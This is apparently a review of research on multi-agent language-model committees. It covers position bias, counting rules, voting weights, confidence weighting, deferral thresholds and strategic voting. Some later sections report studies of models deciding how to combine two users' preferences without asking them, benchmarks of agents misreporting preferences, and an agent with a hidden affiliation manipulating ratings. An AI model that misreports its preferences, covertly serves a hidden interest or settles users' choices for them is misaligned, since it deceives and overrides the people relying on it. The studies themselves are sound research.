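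*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) compares models of very different sizes in five languages. It finds a pronounced position bias in languages other than English and in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). The bias is much weaker in GPT-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4, and models that reason at length before answering show almost none.

Rahman and Salam (2026), in *CCD-Bench*, report negligible position bias even when no single answer is correct. They gave 17 models 2,182 everyday dilemmas, each with ten defensible answers that reflected the values of ten cultural regions. They used a Latin square to put each region's answer in every position equally often. They measured the bias with Cramér's V, which is 0 if the models pick every position equally often and 1 if they always pick the same position. V ranged from 0.05 to 0.09 across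 the ten regions, and they treat anything below 0.10 as negligible.

An effect of that size can still matter in a close vote. For nine of the ten regions, models chose the answer disproportionately often when it was listed first. When they chose the Eastern European answer, it was listed first in 15.5 percent of cases and eighth in 6.4 percent. Both figures would be 10 percent if position made no difference. The answer appeared in both positions equally often, so models were about 2.4 times as likely to choose it when it was first (roughly 9 percent of the time) as when it was eighth (roughly 4 percent). Position had the least effect on the Nordic answer, which was the most popular overall.

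The balanced design kept this bias from distorting the comparison between regions, but the models were still biased. Rahman and Salam also pooled all 17 models, so one model's preference for early places could cancel out another's preference for late places. This wouldn't happen in a committee made up of copies of one model.

### Long lists

A committee that lets its agents write the options can end up with dozens of them. In *Overwhelmed by Choice*, Lin, Seth and colleagues (2026) gave models lists of 5, 10, 20, 40, 80 and 160 options, each with one correct answer, and varied its position evenly from top to bottom. As the lists grew, the models chose options near the top more often. In a medical diagnosis task with 160 options, the three models compared in detail chose from the first fifth of the list 46 to 81 percent of the time.

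The researchers then numbered the options in reverse, giving the earliest ones the highest numbers. The models still favoured early options, so they were responding to position rather than to low numbers. In another test, the researchers kept the wrong options fixed and moved only the correct one. The later the correct option came, the less often the models picked it. They tended to stick with a strong wrong option that they had read near the top of the list.

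Longer prompts alone don't explain this. Adding up to 7,520 tokens of irrelevant text (a token is a short piece of text, often a word) changed accuracy by only a few points in most cases, while adding options lowered it sharply. In a task about finding the right passage, Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy fell from 95 percent with five options to 62 percent with 160. Asking the model to reason step by step raised its accuracy but did little to reduce the bias.

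Stronger models also do worse with long lists. GPT-5.4's accuracy on the diagnosis task fell from 98.5 percent with five options to 77.5 percent with 160 and 49 percent with 640. But Lin and colleagues report only its accuracy, not which positions in the list it favoured, so position bias may not be the cause.

Two remedies each raised Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy by about 20 points with 160 options. One combines the model's answers across several shuffled orders, which a committee can do with almost no extra work if each agent sees its own order. The other splits the list into small groups and sends the winner of each group to the next round. This also reduces position bias, but whoever chooses the groups may gain some influence over the result.

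### Lists sorted by popularity

When a list is long, people may favour early options more than most models do. Hashemi, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades*, adapted Music Lab, a 2006 experiment in which people browsed and downloaded unfamiliar songs. For each of 13 models, 1,440 agents each saw 48 song titles in a separate random order and chose four whose lyrics they wanted to read. Most of the models chose almost evenly from the whole list. Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o mini moderately favoured early titles, and the people in the original experiment favoured them far more.

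A likely reason is that people don't read all 48 titles, whereas a language model processes the whole list. The experiments also differed in that people listened to as many songs as they liked on a website, while every agent had to pick exactly four titles from a text list.

In other versions of the experiment, each agent could see how many recommendations every song had received so far. Some of these versions listed the songs in a random order for each agent, so position couldn't systematically help any one song. Others sorted the songs by popularity, which put the leading song at the top. Sorting moved the final results further from the agents' independent choices in 12 of the 13 models.

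That difference can't be attributed to position bias alone, because the prompt also told the agents that the list was in order of popularity. Hashemi and colleagues suggest putting the least popular songs first to separate the two explanations, but didn't test this. They warn that even a small position bias could lead a group to settle on whatever happened to be at the top early on. Shuffling wouldn't have prevented the herding, though, because all 13 models drifted from their independent choices when they saw the counts, even when each agent got a separate random order.

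### Why the findings differ

Model strength explains part of the disagreement. The models that favoured song titles listed early were among the weakest of the 13, and Lin and colleagues found that choices were most concentrated at the top of the list in their smaller models. List length also matters, because the same model showed more bias when given more options.

Order probably also matters more when the options are close, because position can act as a tie-breaker, and less when one option is clearly best. This would explain why gemma4-31b hardly reacted to order on items it could answer almost perfectly, while other models noticeably favored certain positions when choosing between persuaders. But the models and tasks differed, and none of the experiments varied closeness on its own.

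The studies also measure different things. A model that picks every position equally often has no overall preference for the top or bottom of the list, but its individual answers may still change with the order. Yang and colleagues saw this in group decisions, and a test that only counts how often each position wins would have missed it.

When a committee of strong models chooses among three or four options, their order probably has little effect on most questions. However, order is most likely to matter when a decision is difficult, which is also when a developer has the most reason to set up a committee.

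### Real ballots with a hand-picked first option

Experimenters can shuffle the options, but on many real ballots someone with a stake in the result chooses the order. *Voting Biases in Decentralized Autonomous Organization (DAO) Governance* covers 127,281 proposals and about 51 million votes on Snapshot, the leading platform for DAO votes held off the blockchain. On average, the first option received 70 percent of the voting power. On the nine in ten ballots with two or three options, an even split would have given the first option a half or a third.

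Most of that advantage comes from factors other than position bias. Proposal authors set the order of the options and tend to vote for the one they listed first. Where the data show the author's choice, 73 percent of first options had the author's vote, compared with 21 percent of second options. First options were also much more likely to express approval, partly because Snapshot's standard yes-or-no format always puts "yes" at the top.

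The study separates these influences by using ballots where they favor different options, such as those where the author backed the second option. A regression estimates how an option's share of the voting power changes when one feature changes and the others stay the same. It also accounts for the number of options, the length of their wording, the voting system and lasting differences between DAOs.

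| Feature of the option | Extra share of voting power |
|---|---|
| The author voted for it | 58.8 percentage points |
| It expresses approval | 27.1 percentage points |
| It comes first instead of second | 7.7 percentage points |

When a ballot's author voted on it, the option listed first had an advantage of only 4.3 points. But the author's support may be more effective when it goes to the first option. Excluding the author's own vote, the author's choice had an advantage of 42.4 points when it was listed first and 17.6 points when it was listed elsewhere. Voters could usually see the author's vote and the running total, and on ballots with at least ten voters, the author voted first 54 percent of the time.

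These are still associations, because nobody randomised the order. A ballot author who knows from earlier discussion which option the members want may list it first, and the regression would then count some of that option's popularity as an effect of position. The study recommends randomising the order of the non-default options, and hiding the running total where herding is a concern.

An agent committee's log can be misleading in the same way. If a coordinating program always lists its own recommendation first and that option usually wins, the agents may be favouring whatever is listed first, following the recommendation or recognising a good option. Unlike the researchers who studied DAOs, a developer can rerun the same votes with the options in a different order to see whether order affects the result.

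### Approval ballots read in sequence

Order can also matter for another reason when agents consider the options one at a time. *Anchor-proofness in Voting* (Fioravanti and Terzopoulou, 2026) models voters who approve an option only if it is acceptable and better than every option they have already seen. They can't withdraw an approval later.

In one example, two of five voters prefer A and three prefer B, but all five find both acceptable. If everyone reads A first, the two who prefer A approve only A. The other three approve A, then approve B because they prefer it. A wins, although a majority prefers B.

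| Order of reading | Approvals for A | Approvals for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads A first | 5 | 3 | A |
| Everyone reads B first | 2 | 5 | B |
| Everyone reads their favourite first | 2 | 3 | B |

A better counting rule can't solve this. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou prove that any rule that uses only approval ballots and is never affected by reading order must give the same result whatever the voters approve. Under any other rule, changing one voter's ballot changes the result in some situations, and the setter can make such a change by showing that voter the options in a different order, even if that voter is the only one who judges options this way.

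Under approval voting, a setter who knows nothing about the voters' preferences can't safely manipulate the order, because the change might backfire. But even limited knowledge, such as how many voters rank each option first or find it acceptable, can make manipulation possible.

Shuffling separately for each voter removes the setter's control but leaves the result partly to chance. In the five-voter example, B would win 50 percent of the time, A would win 19 percent, and the rest would be ties. Fioravanti and Terzopoulou point out that a group may want a procedure that gives a sound result every time, not just on average.

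Their model describes a known human tendency, and they didn't test it on language models. An agent that reads the full list before answering can compare later options with earlier ones and needn't commit partway through. The model fits better when a program asks about each option in turn within one conversation. Asking about each option in a fresh prompt would remove the anchor, since the agent would have no earlier option to compare with. But the five voters would then approve both options, which would tie 5–5.

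## How do the counting rule and the weights change the result?

Even if every agent reads the options carefully and ranks them honestly, the designer still has to choose how to count the rankings. In the nine-agent committee, four agents rank the options "deploy", "test first", "hand to a person". Three rank them in the reverse order, and two rank them "test first", "hand to a person", "deploy". The designer can get any of the three results from these rankings by changing only the counting rule.

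| Rule | Count | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| Plurality | deploy 4, hand to a person 3, test first 2 | deploy |
| Borda count | test first 11, deploy 8, hand to a person 8 | test first |
| Instant runoff | "test first" drops out, then hand to a person 5, deploy 4 | hand to a person |

The Borda count elects "test first" because seven agents rank it second. Instant runoff eliminates it before those second places can count for anything.

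Most other well-known rules also elect "test first". Ranked Pairs and Schulze's method elect it because it is the Condorcet winner. Minimax picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest, and "test first" has no defeats. If no option has a majority of first places, Bucklin voting adds the second places, which gives "test first" nine votes, "hand to a person" five and "deploy" four.

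### How much a second place is worth

Suppose a first place earns 1 point, a second place earns *s* points, with *s* between 0 and 1, and a third place earns nothing. Plurality and the Borda count then differ only in the value of *s*. No agent ranks "deploy" second, so it always scores 4. "Test first" scores 2 + 7*s* and "hand to a person" scores 3 + 2*s*.

| Value of a second place | deploy | test first | hand to a person |
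|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (plurality) | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| 2/7 | 4 | 4 | 3.6 |
| 1/2 (Borda count) | 4 | 5.5 | 4 |
| 1 | 4 | 9 | 5 |

"Test first" overtakes "deploy" when 2 + 7*s* is greater than 4, that is, when *s* is greater than 2/7 (about 0.29). So the committee chooses "deploy" if *s* is 0.25 and "test first" if *s* is 0.3. "Hand to a person" can't win at any value of *s*, because it passes "deploy" only when *s* is above 1/2, and by then "test first" is well ahead. To win, it needs a rule that eliminates options, such as instant runoff.

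The designer can't determine the right value of *s* from the rankings. A high value suits agents that like their second choice almost as much as their first, and a low value suits agents that strongly dislike their second choice. Range voting avoids the problem by asking each agent to score every option and adding up the scores, but a score of 7 then has to mean the same thing from every agent.

### Weights and voting power

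The designer can also give some agents more weight than others, but an agent's weight is a poor guide to its influence. Suppose three agents with a total weight of 7 vote on a proposal that needs 4 to pass. If their weights are 3, 2 and 2, any two of them can pass it and none can do so alone, so all three have equal power. If their weights are 4, 2 and 1, the first agent alone decides the result and the other two have no influence. *Collective decision efficiency and optimal voting mechanisms* (2015) warns that even a slight change in the weights can make some voters irrelevant.

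The Banzhaf index measures this. *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy* (2015) defines it as the share of all possible combinations of the other voters' votes in which a given voter's support turns a losing side into a winning one. Each of the three agents faces four combinations, because the other two can each vote yes or no.

| Weights | Weight needed to pass | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Agent 3 |
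|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 2, 2 | 4 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 5 | 3/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 3, 2, 2 | 6 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| 4, 2, 1 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first three rows have the same weights, but raising the threshold from 4 to 5 gives agent 1 a veto, and raising it to 6 gives every agent a veto. A designer can therefore seek a particular balance of power by adjusting either the weights or the threshold, as *Shapley Values in Weighted Voting Games with Random Weights* (2016) points out.

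The main alternative is the Shapley index, which takes every order in which the voters could join a coalition one at a time and counts how often each voter brings the coalition up to the threshold. In the second row, it gives agent 1 two thirds of the power and the others a sixth each. According to *Voting Behaviour and Power in Online Democracy*, the Banzhaf index suits voters who decide independently and the Shapley index suits voters who resemble one another. Copies of one model probably fit the second description better.

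With three agents, two options and simple majority rule, weights can change the result only if one agent outweighs the other two combined. That agent then decides every vote alone. Otherwise any two agents outvote the third, as they would without weights. Weights of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3 look very unequal but never change the result, because 0.8 and 0.3 add up to more than 0.9. With three options, weights also matter when every agent picks a different option, because the agent with the largest weight wins.

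The importance of a vote also depends on how the others vote. Sarpe, Georgakopoulos and Gionis (2026), in *Exact power indices for plurality-voting ensembles*, measure this with the Banzhaf value, which is how much a member adds to a group's chance of a right answer, averaged over every smaller group it could join. Every member has one vote, and a random draw breaks ties. With two options and *n* members, of whom *m* are wrong, the Banzhaf value of a correct member is (C(*n*, *m*) + 1) / 2ⁿ. For nine members, that is about 0.25 if they split 5–4 in favour of the right answer and 0.02 if they split 8–1. Because a correct vote has about 13 times the value in the closer decision, an agent's accuracy alone doesn't show how much it contributes.

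### Weights based on accuracy

If a question has a right answer and the designer knows how often each agent is right, there is a best set of weights. Ai and colleagues prove that when the agents' errors are independent and each question has *K* options, an agent with accuracy *x* should get a weight of ln((*K* − 1)*x* / (1 − *x*)). An agent that guesses at random gets a weight of zero. Equally accurate agents get equal weights, so a plain vote is best for independent answers from one model.

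For agents that are right 90, 80, 70 and 60 percent of the time on questions with two options, the weights are 2.20, 1.39, 0.85 and 0.41. The three smaller weights add up to 2.64, so the committee follows its best agent unless the other three all disagree with it. Ai and colleagues simulated 10,000 such questions.

| Method | Two options | Four options |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 85.1 percent right | 92.6 percent right |
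| Best agent alone | 90.3 percent right | 89.9 percent right |
| Best weights | 91.4 percent right | 94.9 percent right |

The unweighted committee did worse than its best member with two options but better with four, because wrong votes tend to scatter over several options when errors are independent.

Designers often don't know how accurate each model is. Ai and colleagues estimate this from how often the models agree with one another, which requires no answer key. With GPT-4o and three smaller models, weights based on these estimates raised accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, from 89.3 percent under equal weights to 90.4 percent. The best of the four models scored 91.0 percent alone, but a designer without an answer key wouldn't have known which one it was. On questions where at least two of the models had chosen the same wrong answer, weighting raised accuracy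 from 17 to 25 percent.

### Confidence as a weight

A weight based on past accuracy stays the same for every question, while in confidence-weighted voting an agent's weight can vary between questions. Each agent states how sure it is of its answer, and the program adds up the confidence for each answer.

The designer then has to turn the confidence words into numbers, and the choice of numbers can decide the result. Suppose the four agents that favour "deploy" are moderately confident and the other five, three of which favour "hand to a person", are very confident. If "very" counts as 3 and "moderately" as 2, "hand to a person" beats "deploy" by 9 to 8. If "very" counts as 9 and "moderately" as 7, the same votes and confidence levels make "deploy" win by 28 to 27.

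*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) tested both kinds of scale with GPT-4.1 nano, a small model, on eight classification tasks. The model answered each question 16 times. Weighting answers by three levels of confidence, with weights of 3, 2 and 1, gave better results than an unweighted vote, and a score from 0 to 10 gave the best results. The paper presents this as an illustration and advises designers to test any such scheme on their own task first.

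Researchers usually ask whether confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers given with 80 percent confidence are right 80 percent of the time. *Confidence Composition for Multiagent Language Model Systems* (Elahi, Curry and Di Eugenio, 2026) distinguishes calibration from discrimination, which is whether confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones. Weighted voting needs discrimination. If every agent is right 80 percent of the time and always reports 80 percent confidence, all of them are perfectly calibrated, but their weights are equal and the result is the same as in an ordinary vote.

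*Process Supervision of Confidence Margin for Calibrated LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared plain and confidence-weighted votes among many attempts by the same model. Weighting raised accuracy by 1.5 percentage points after one training method and by 0.4 after another. After a third, it lowered accuracy by 0.8 points because that model's stated confidence took only a few distinct values and was almost useless for telling which attempts were right.

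Calibration matters when a committee mixes models, because a model that states 90 percent confidence may be right only as often as another that states 70 percent. *MARGIN* (2026) multiplies each model's stated confidence by a correction factor before adding up the votes. Its mathematical guarantee covers the corrected confidence but not the vote, partly because the models' errors may be correlated.

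The same problem affects the committee's overall confidence. Suppose two agents give the same answer, each with 80 percent confidence. If their evidence is independent, the program should multiply their odds, 4 to 1 and 4 to 1, to get 16 to 1, or 94 percent. If both rely on the same evidence, their agreement adds nothing, and the average of 80 percent is right. Elahi and colleagues found that multiplying the odds produced too much confidence in two-agent debates. They corrected this by multiplying the combined log odds by a factor below one, fitted to earlier questions. A factor of one half would bring the 94 percent back to 80. The correction doesn't change which answer wins, so it is useful mainly to a program that uses the committee's confidence to decide whether to act.

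### A threshold for acting

In *From Debate to Decision* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2026), Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 32B debate a multiple-choice question over four rounds. In each round, every model gives a probability for every option, and a program averages the three probabilities for each option with equal weights.

To set a cut-off, the program then runs the same debate on questions with known answers and records the average probability the models gave each right answer. It chooses the cut-off so that about 95 percent of the right answers reach it. For a new question, the program keeps every option that reaches the cut-off. If one option is left, the program acts on it. If several are left, it sends that shortlist to a person, and if none is left, it flags the question for a full review.

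The cut-offs varied widely between subjects on MMLU-Pro, a harder exam with ten options per question. After the last round, an option needed an average probability of 26 percent to stay on the list in mathematics, but only 0.3 percent in law. In law, the models had given some right answers almost no probability, so the program had to keep nearly seven of the ten options on average.

All three models ended up agreeing on a wrong answer in 586 of 4,158 test questions. The program kept more than one option in 82 percent of these cases, so a person would have seen them. But it also did so in 32 percent of the cases where the models agreed on the right answer. A much simpler rule, to act only if the leading option's average probability is at least 95 percent, caught 79 percent of the wrong agreements and stopped 27 percent of the right ones. The program's advantages over this rule are its shortlist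 and the guarantee that, on average, the shortlist contains the right answer about as often as the designer specified.

That guarantee covers questions like those used to set the cut-off, and it holds only if the designer fixes the number of rounds in advance. It does not cover the worst cases within a single subject. In mathematics, the program caught only four of the 35 wrong agreements. If it stopped as soon as one option was left, it acted on 98 percent of the mathematics questions and 6 percent of the law questions. Giving more weight to the more certain models made little difference, so the designer influenced the result here mostly through the cut-off.

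### Which rule gets the most answers right?

The classic argument for majority voting is the Condorcet jury theorem. If each voter is right more than half the time and their errors are independent, the chance that the majority is right approaches 100 percent as the group grows. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (2026) points out that the errors of language-model agents are often not independent, because the agents share training data and influence one another. A better counting rule can't do much if most of the rankings contain the same mistake.

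In early experiments, holding a vote mattered more than the choice of counting rule. In 2024 Zhao and colleagues had ten copies of a model rank the answers to exam questions, then applied different rules to the rankings. On MMLU, a single GPT-4 ranking picked at random had the right answer on top 75.6 percent of the time. Plurality raised this to 82.5 percent, and five other ranking rules, including the Borda count and instant runoff, all reached 81.9 percent. On MMLU-Pro, GPT-4 gained less than one point under any of these rules.

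Zhao and colleagues also replaced some of the ten agents with random voters. Most rules held up until about four agents were voting at random, and plurality did surprisingly well. Plurality was worse at ruling out bad answers, a task at which the Borda count and Ranked Pairs were among the strongest. A designer who wants a shortlist may therefore need a different rule from one who wants a single winner.

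Comparisons between voting and consensus have found larger differences. Tillmann (2025), in *Literature Review Of Multi-Agent Debate For Problem-Solving*, uses "consensus" to mean that no agent disagrees with the proposed answer. In *Voting or Consensus?* (2025), consensus methods improved results by 2.8 percent on knowledge tasks, while voting improved them by 13.2 percent on reasoning tasks. *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, a 2024 thesis that used Llama 3 models, found the same pattern, and also found that changing the information agents had when they voted made little difference. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the counting rule, because agents seeking a consensus keep rewriting their answers until they agree.

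The medical study *When Agents Disagree* isolates the counting rule better because it applied seven rules to the same probabilities from five agents for each case. It used up to 2,000 synthetic patients per model. The five agents ran on the same model but had different instructions, such as to favour common or rare diseases. Range voting here means adding up the agents' probabilities for each disease.

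| Model | Plurality | Borda count | Instant runoff | Ranked Pairs | Range voting |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 71.5 | 71.3 | 72.1 | 71.7 | 72.7 |
| Mistral-Small-3.1-24B | 71.4 | 72.5 | 72.3 | 72.3 | 73.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54.1 | 54.2 | 54.0 | 54.5 | 57.9 |
| GLM-4-32B | 65.3 | 64.3 | 64.8 | 65.6 | 65.1 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 76.8 | 77.6 | 77.2 | 77.1 | 77.8 |

For four of the five models, the best and worst rules differed by less than two percentage points in correct diagnoses. Range voting was usually the most accurate, probably because it keeps information that rankings discard. It had done badly with most of the small models in the 2024 experiments, so its success depends on whether the agents can produce sensible scores.

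The rule mattered more in cases where the five agents disagreed. Range voting beat plurality by 5.6 points with Llama and by 4.4 with Mistral, but lost by 0.6 with GLM. No rule got much more than half of these cases right. The agents' mistakes were correlated. When the plurality winner and a sixth agent on the same model were both wrong, they named the same disease 59 to 77 percent of the time.

Adding a judge's opinion to the count can recover some right answers that only a minority support, but it can also overturn a majority that is right. In *Candidate supply and answer selection shape the value of LLM judging*, picking the judge's favourite did better than majority voting on 54.5 percent of the questions where only a minority of answers were right, and worse on 24.5 percent. Where most answers were right, it did better on 8.7 percent of questions and worse on 17.6 percent.

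### When there is no right answer

None of these scores would help a designer whose agents represent people with different interests. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that exams with right answers are an imperfect test of collective decisions, and suggest a benchmark for how well a decision represents the agents' preferences. For such a committee, a designer can check whether the rule elects a Condorcet winner when one exists, or how bad the result is for the agent that likes it least. These standards can conflict, and accuracy data can't settle which matters more.

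It makes sense to give more weight to an agent that is usually right about diagnoses, but no agent can be "usually right" about whose neighbourhood should get a new bus route. On such a question, weighting votes by confidence would reward whichever agent stated its wishes most forcefully. Fairness may still justify unequal weights if some agents represent more people than others.

*Addressing the alignment problem in transportation policy making* (2025) describes a simulated referendum in which 77 language-model agents, representing residents of Chicago's communities, voted on transport policies. Instant runoff and a ballot with five approvals per agent gave similar results. When agents could approve as many policies as they liked, the votes were more scattered and the results differed noticeably. The agents received different instructions for each method, so some of the difference may come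 from how they voted rather than how the votes were counted.

The counting rule tends to affect lower places more than first place. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025) used three voting rules to rank the entries in a contest for AI agents. One entry was first or joint first in the reported rankings for two rules and a top contender under the third. A different entry was joint first under one rule, second under another and sixth under the remaining one. A committee that funds its top five projects therefore has more reason to worry about the counting rule than one that picks a single winner.

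### Who chooses the rule?

A designer can avoid choosing a rule by giving the agents' preferences to a language model and asking for a recommendation. In *Who Chooses How Preferences Are Aggregated?* (August 2026), Yuxuan Du tested whether models then choose how to combine the preferences or return that choice to the users.

In each case, two users had rated five options and needed one joint recommendation. Du compared two established rules. One picks the option with the highest total rating. The other takes the lower of each option's two ratings and picks the option where that rating is highest.

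| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First user | 0 | 4 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| Second user | 4 | 2 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Total | 4 | 6 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Lower rating | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 2 |

C has the highest total, but the first user rated it 1 out of 10, while both users rated D a 4. The ratings alone can't determine which is the better joint choice.

Du used 1,000 sets of random ratings and 1,000 sets of real film ratings. In 600 of each, the two rules picked different options. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen 3.6 Plus each saw every case three times, for a total of 18,000 responses. One version of the request didn't say who should decide how to combine the ratings. In another, the users kept that decision and told the model to consult them if reasonable methods could give different answers. In the third, the users authorised the model to choose a method and asked it to explain its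 approach briefly.

| Share of conflicting cases in which the model recommended one option | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody said who should choose the method | 93.3 percent | 97.9 percent | 96.1 percent |
| Users kept the choice | 0.08 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Users gave the model the choice | 100 percent | 100 percent | 100 percent |

The 0.08 percent is one response out of 1,200. When the users kept the choice, the models almost always explained which option each method would favour and asked which method to use. They were largely following instructions, since the users had told them to ask. The first row is more worrying, because there the models nearly always settled the question without asking the users first.

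Du also checked that the models weren't simply refusing to recommend anything when users kept the choice. When both users had the same favourite, GPT recommended an option in 100 percent of cases, Claude in 98.5 percent and Qwen in 82.8 percent. When their favourites differed but the two rules agreed, GPT recommended an option in 1.0 percent of cases, Claude in 65.3 percent and Qwen in 20.3 percent. GPT's low rate in the second case is defensible because another reasonable rule might have picked a different option.

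When the models did choose, they differed in how often they picked the option with the highest total in the conflicting cases, as the next table shows. Nearly all their other choices were the option whose lower rating was highest.

| Ratings and instructions | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Sonnet 5 | Qwen 3.6 Plus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random ratings, nobody said who should choose | 95.5 percent | 43.9 percent | 59.2 percent |
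| Random ratings, model had the choice | 79.2 percent | 52.8 percent | 81.0 percent |
| Film ratings, nobody said who should choose | 55.6 percent | 26.9 percent | 60.9 percent |
| Film ratings, model had the choice | 58.3 percent | 40.5 percent | 86.0 percent |

These differences come from how the models behaved when nobody specified a rule, not from a lack of skill. When Du told them which rule to apply, they picked the right option in all 1,500 trials. Replacing one model with another could therefore change whose interests win, even though both can apply a stated rule correctly.

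The audit covers only two users, five options and explicit numerical ratings, and a model might behave differently in a longer negotiation. Even in this simple setting, a model's choice of method wasn't stable. When Du repeated an identical request, the recommendation changed in 8.0 percent of cases for GPT, 10.0 percent for Qwen and 20.4 percent for Claude. Presenting the same ratings as a restaurant choice raised the rates for GPT and Qwen to 15.2 and 17.6 percent. A designer who leaves the rule to the model therefore can't assume it will treat the same preferences the same way each time.

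## Do AI agents vote strategically?

The discussion of counting rules so far has assumed that agents vote sincerely. But an agent can sometimes get a better outcome by voting strategically, which means misreporting its preferences. Voting theory shows that this is possible under nearly every rule, but there is very little evidence on how often language models do it.

### The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem

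Allan Gibbard in 1973 and Mark Satterthwaite in 1975 proved that under almost any voting rule, voters can sometimes benefit from misreporting their preferences. Their theorem covers rules that pick exactly one winner for every possible set of rankings, without using chance. If there are at least three options, each can win, and no voter is a dictator whose favourite always wins, then for at least one set of rankings, some voter can get an outcome it prefers by submitting a false ranking.

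*Do Large Language Model Voters Strategize?* (Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with three voters under plurality voting. One votes for A, one votes for B, and the third prefers C to B and B to A. If the third voter chooses C, all three options tie, and the tie-breaking order elects A, that voter's last choice. If the third voter chooses B instead, B wins 2–1.

In the nine-agent committee, "deploy" wins under plurality with four votes because its five opponents split, three for "hand to a person" and two for "test first". Each of these groups ranks the other's favourite second and "deploy" last. At least two opponents would have to switch their votes to defeat "deploy" outright, because one switch could produce at most a tie.

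| Who misreports | deploy | test first | hand to a person | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 4 | 2 | 3 | deploy |
| The three vote for "test first" | 4 | 5 | 0 | test first |
| The two vote for "hand to a person" | 4 | 0 | 5 | hand to a person |
| Both groups misreport | 4 | 3 | 2 | deploy |

The three agents that favor "hand to a person" can get their second choice, "test first", instead of their last, "deploy", by switching their votes. The two that favor "test first" can also avoid "deploy" by switching to "hand to a person", and each group would rather the other switched. If both groups switch without consulting each other, "deploy" still wins.

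The theorem guarantees only that in at least one profile, an agent can gain by misreporting its ranking. Under the Borda count, none of the three groups can gain from misreporting these rankings. "Test first" wins, and neither "deploy" nor "hand to a person" can get more than 8 of the 27 points unless agents outside its own group rank it higher. Under instant runoff, "hand to a person" wins, but the four agents that favour deployment can gain by misreporting. If two of them rank their second choice, "test first", at the top, "deploy" is eliminated and "test first" wins 6–3.

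A designer can avoid the theorem's conclusion by giving up one of its conditions. If the program picked one agent at random and followed its first choice, no agent could gain by lying, but the committee would deploy four times in nine. Restricting preferences also works. When agents choose a number on a single scale and each prefers numbers closer to its ideal, the program can take the median of their reported ideals, and no agent gains by exaggerating. If the ideals are 25, 40 and 70 percent, the agent that wants 70 gets 40 whether it reports 70 or 100.

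### A benchmark that has no results for language models yet

An agent may vote sincerely because it can't find a better vote, because it isn't inclined to cast one, or because its instructions call for honesty. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues designed a test that can separate some of these explanations. A language model receives its preferences, the votes of four other voters, the voting rule and the tie-breaking order, then submits its own vote. A program works out the winner for every vote the model could have cast (at most 120 rankings or 32 sets of approvals) and identifies exactly which votes would have helped.

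The test contains 600 elections with three to five options. In half of them, the model could gain by misreporting its preferences. The voting rules are plurality, the Borda count, approval voting, instant runoff and Copeland's rule, which gives an option one point for each head-to-head win and half a point for each tie. The model votes in each election under four instructions. The first is to follow its true preferences, and the second includes a reminder that honest voting is important. The third is to get the best winner it can with any valid vote, and the fourth has the same aim but casts the model as an expert in voting theory.

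The benchmark then reports separate rates for finding a profitable misreport, finding the best one, misreporting without gain when a profitable one existed, and misreporting when none existed. It counts invalid votes separately. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues have published these rates only for three simple programs, which can serve as baselines for future results.

| Voter | Found a profitable misreport | Found the best one | Misreported without gain | Misreported needlessly |
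|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always sincere | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |
| Random valid vote | 22.0 percent | 20.8 percent | 70.8 percent | 92.8 percent |
| Exact search | 100 percent | 100 percent | 0 percent | 0 percent |

There is no reliable figure for how often an AI agent misreports its preferences in an ordinary vote. One paper planned to collect 9,600 responses from four models but reports none, and it found no peer-reviewed study that measures these rates for language models.

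The nearest evidence on how hard voting rules are to manipulate is a 2025 study by Holliday, Kristoffersen and Pacuit, which Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues summarise. The researchers trained more than 100,000 small neural networks to manipulate elections with limited information, and found the Borda count relatively easy to exploit and instant runoff relatively hard. In the benchmark, however, random votes succeed 30 percent of the time under instant runoff and 13 percent under the Borda count, so a success rate is hard to interpret without the matching random rate.

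Even with results, the benchmark would measure ability and the effect of instructions more than inclination, because all four instructions push the model towards honesty or winning and none is a plain request to vote. The rate of needless misreports could also be misleading. Under plurality, only first places count, but a model that accidentally swapped its last two options would still count as misreporting. Under approval voting, the benchmark treats approving the top half of the options as the sincere vote, so an agent that approves only its favourite counts as manipulating, although it has said nothing false about its ranking.

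Lack of ability is probably not the main obstacle to strategic voting for the best current models. An agent that can run code could do the same search in a few lines if it knew how the others would vote. In a real committee it may have to guess, and a wrong guess can backfire. For example, if the committee uses the Borda count and two of the four "deploy" agents rank "test first" last to lower its score, "hand to a person" wins by 10 points to 9, and they get their least preferred outcome.

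### An agent with a hidden interest

In *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent*, Zaman, Nordby and Heiding (2026) had five agents rate four candidates on several criteria, using whole numbers from 0 to 20. One agent had a private affiliation with a candidate, which gave it a reason to misreport, and the other four were neutral. The agents rated the candidates privately, discussed them in public for two rounds and then rated them again. Six recent models played the affiliated agent in a total of 1,080 runs.

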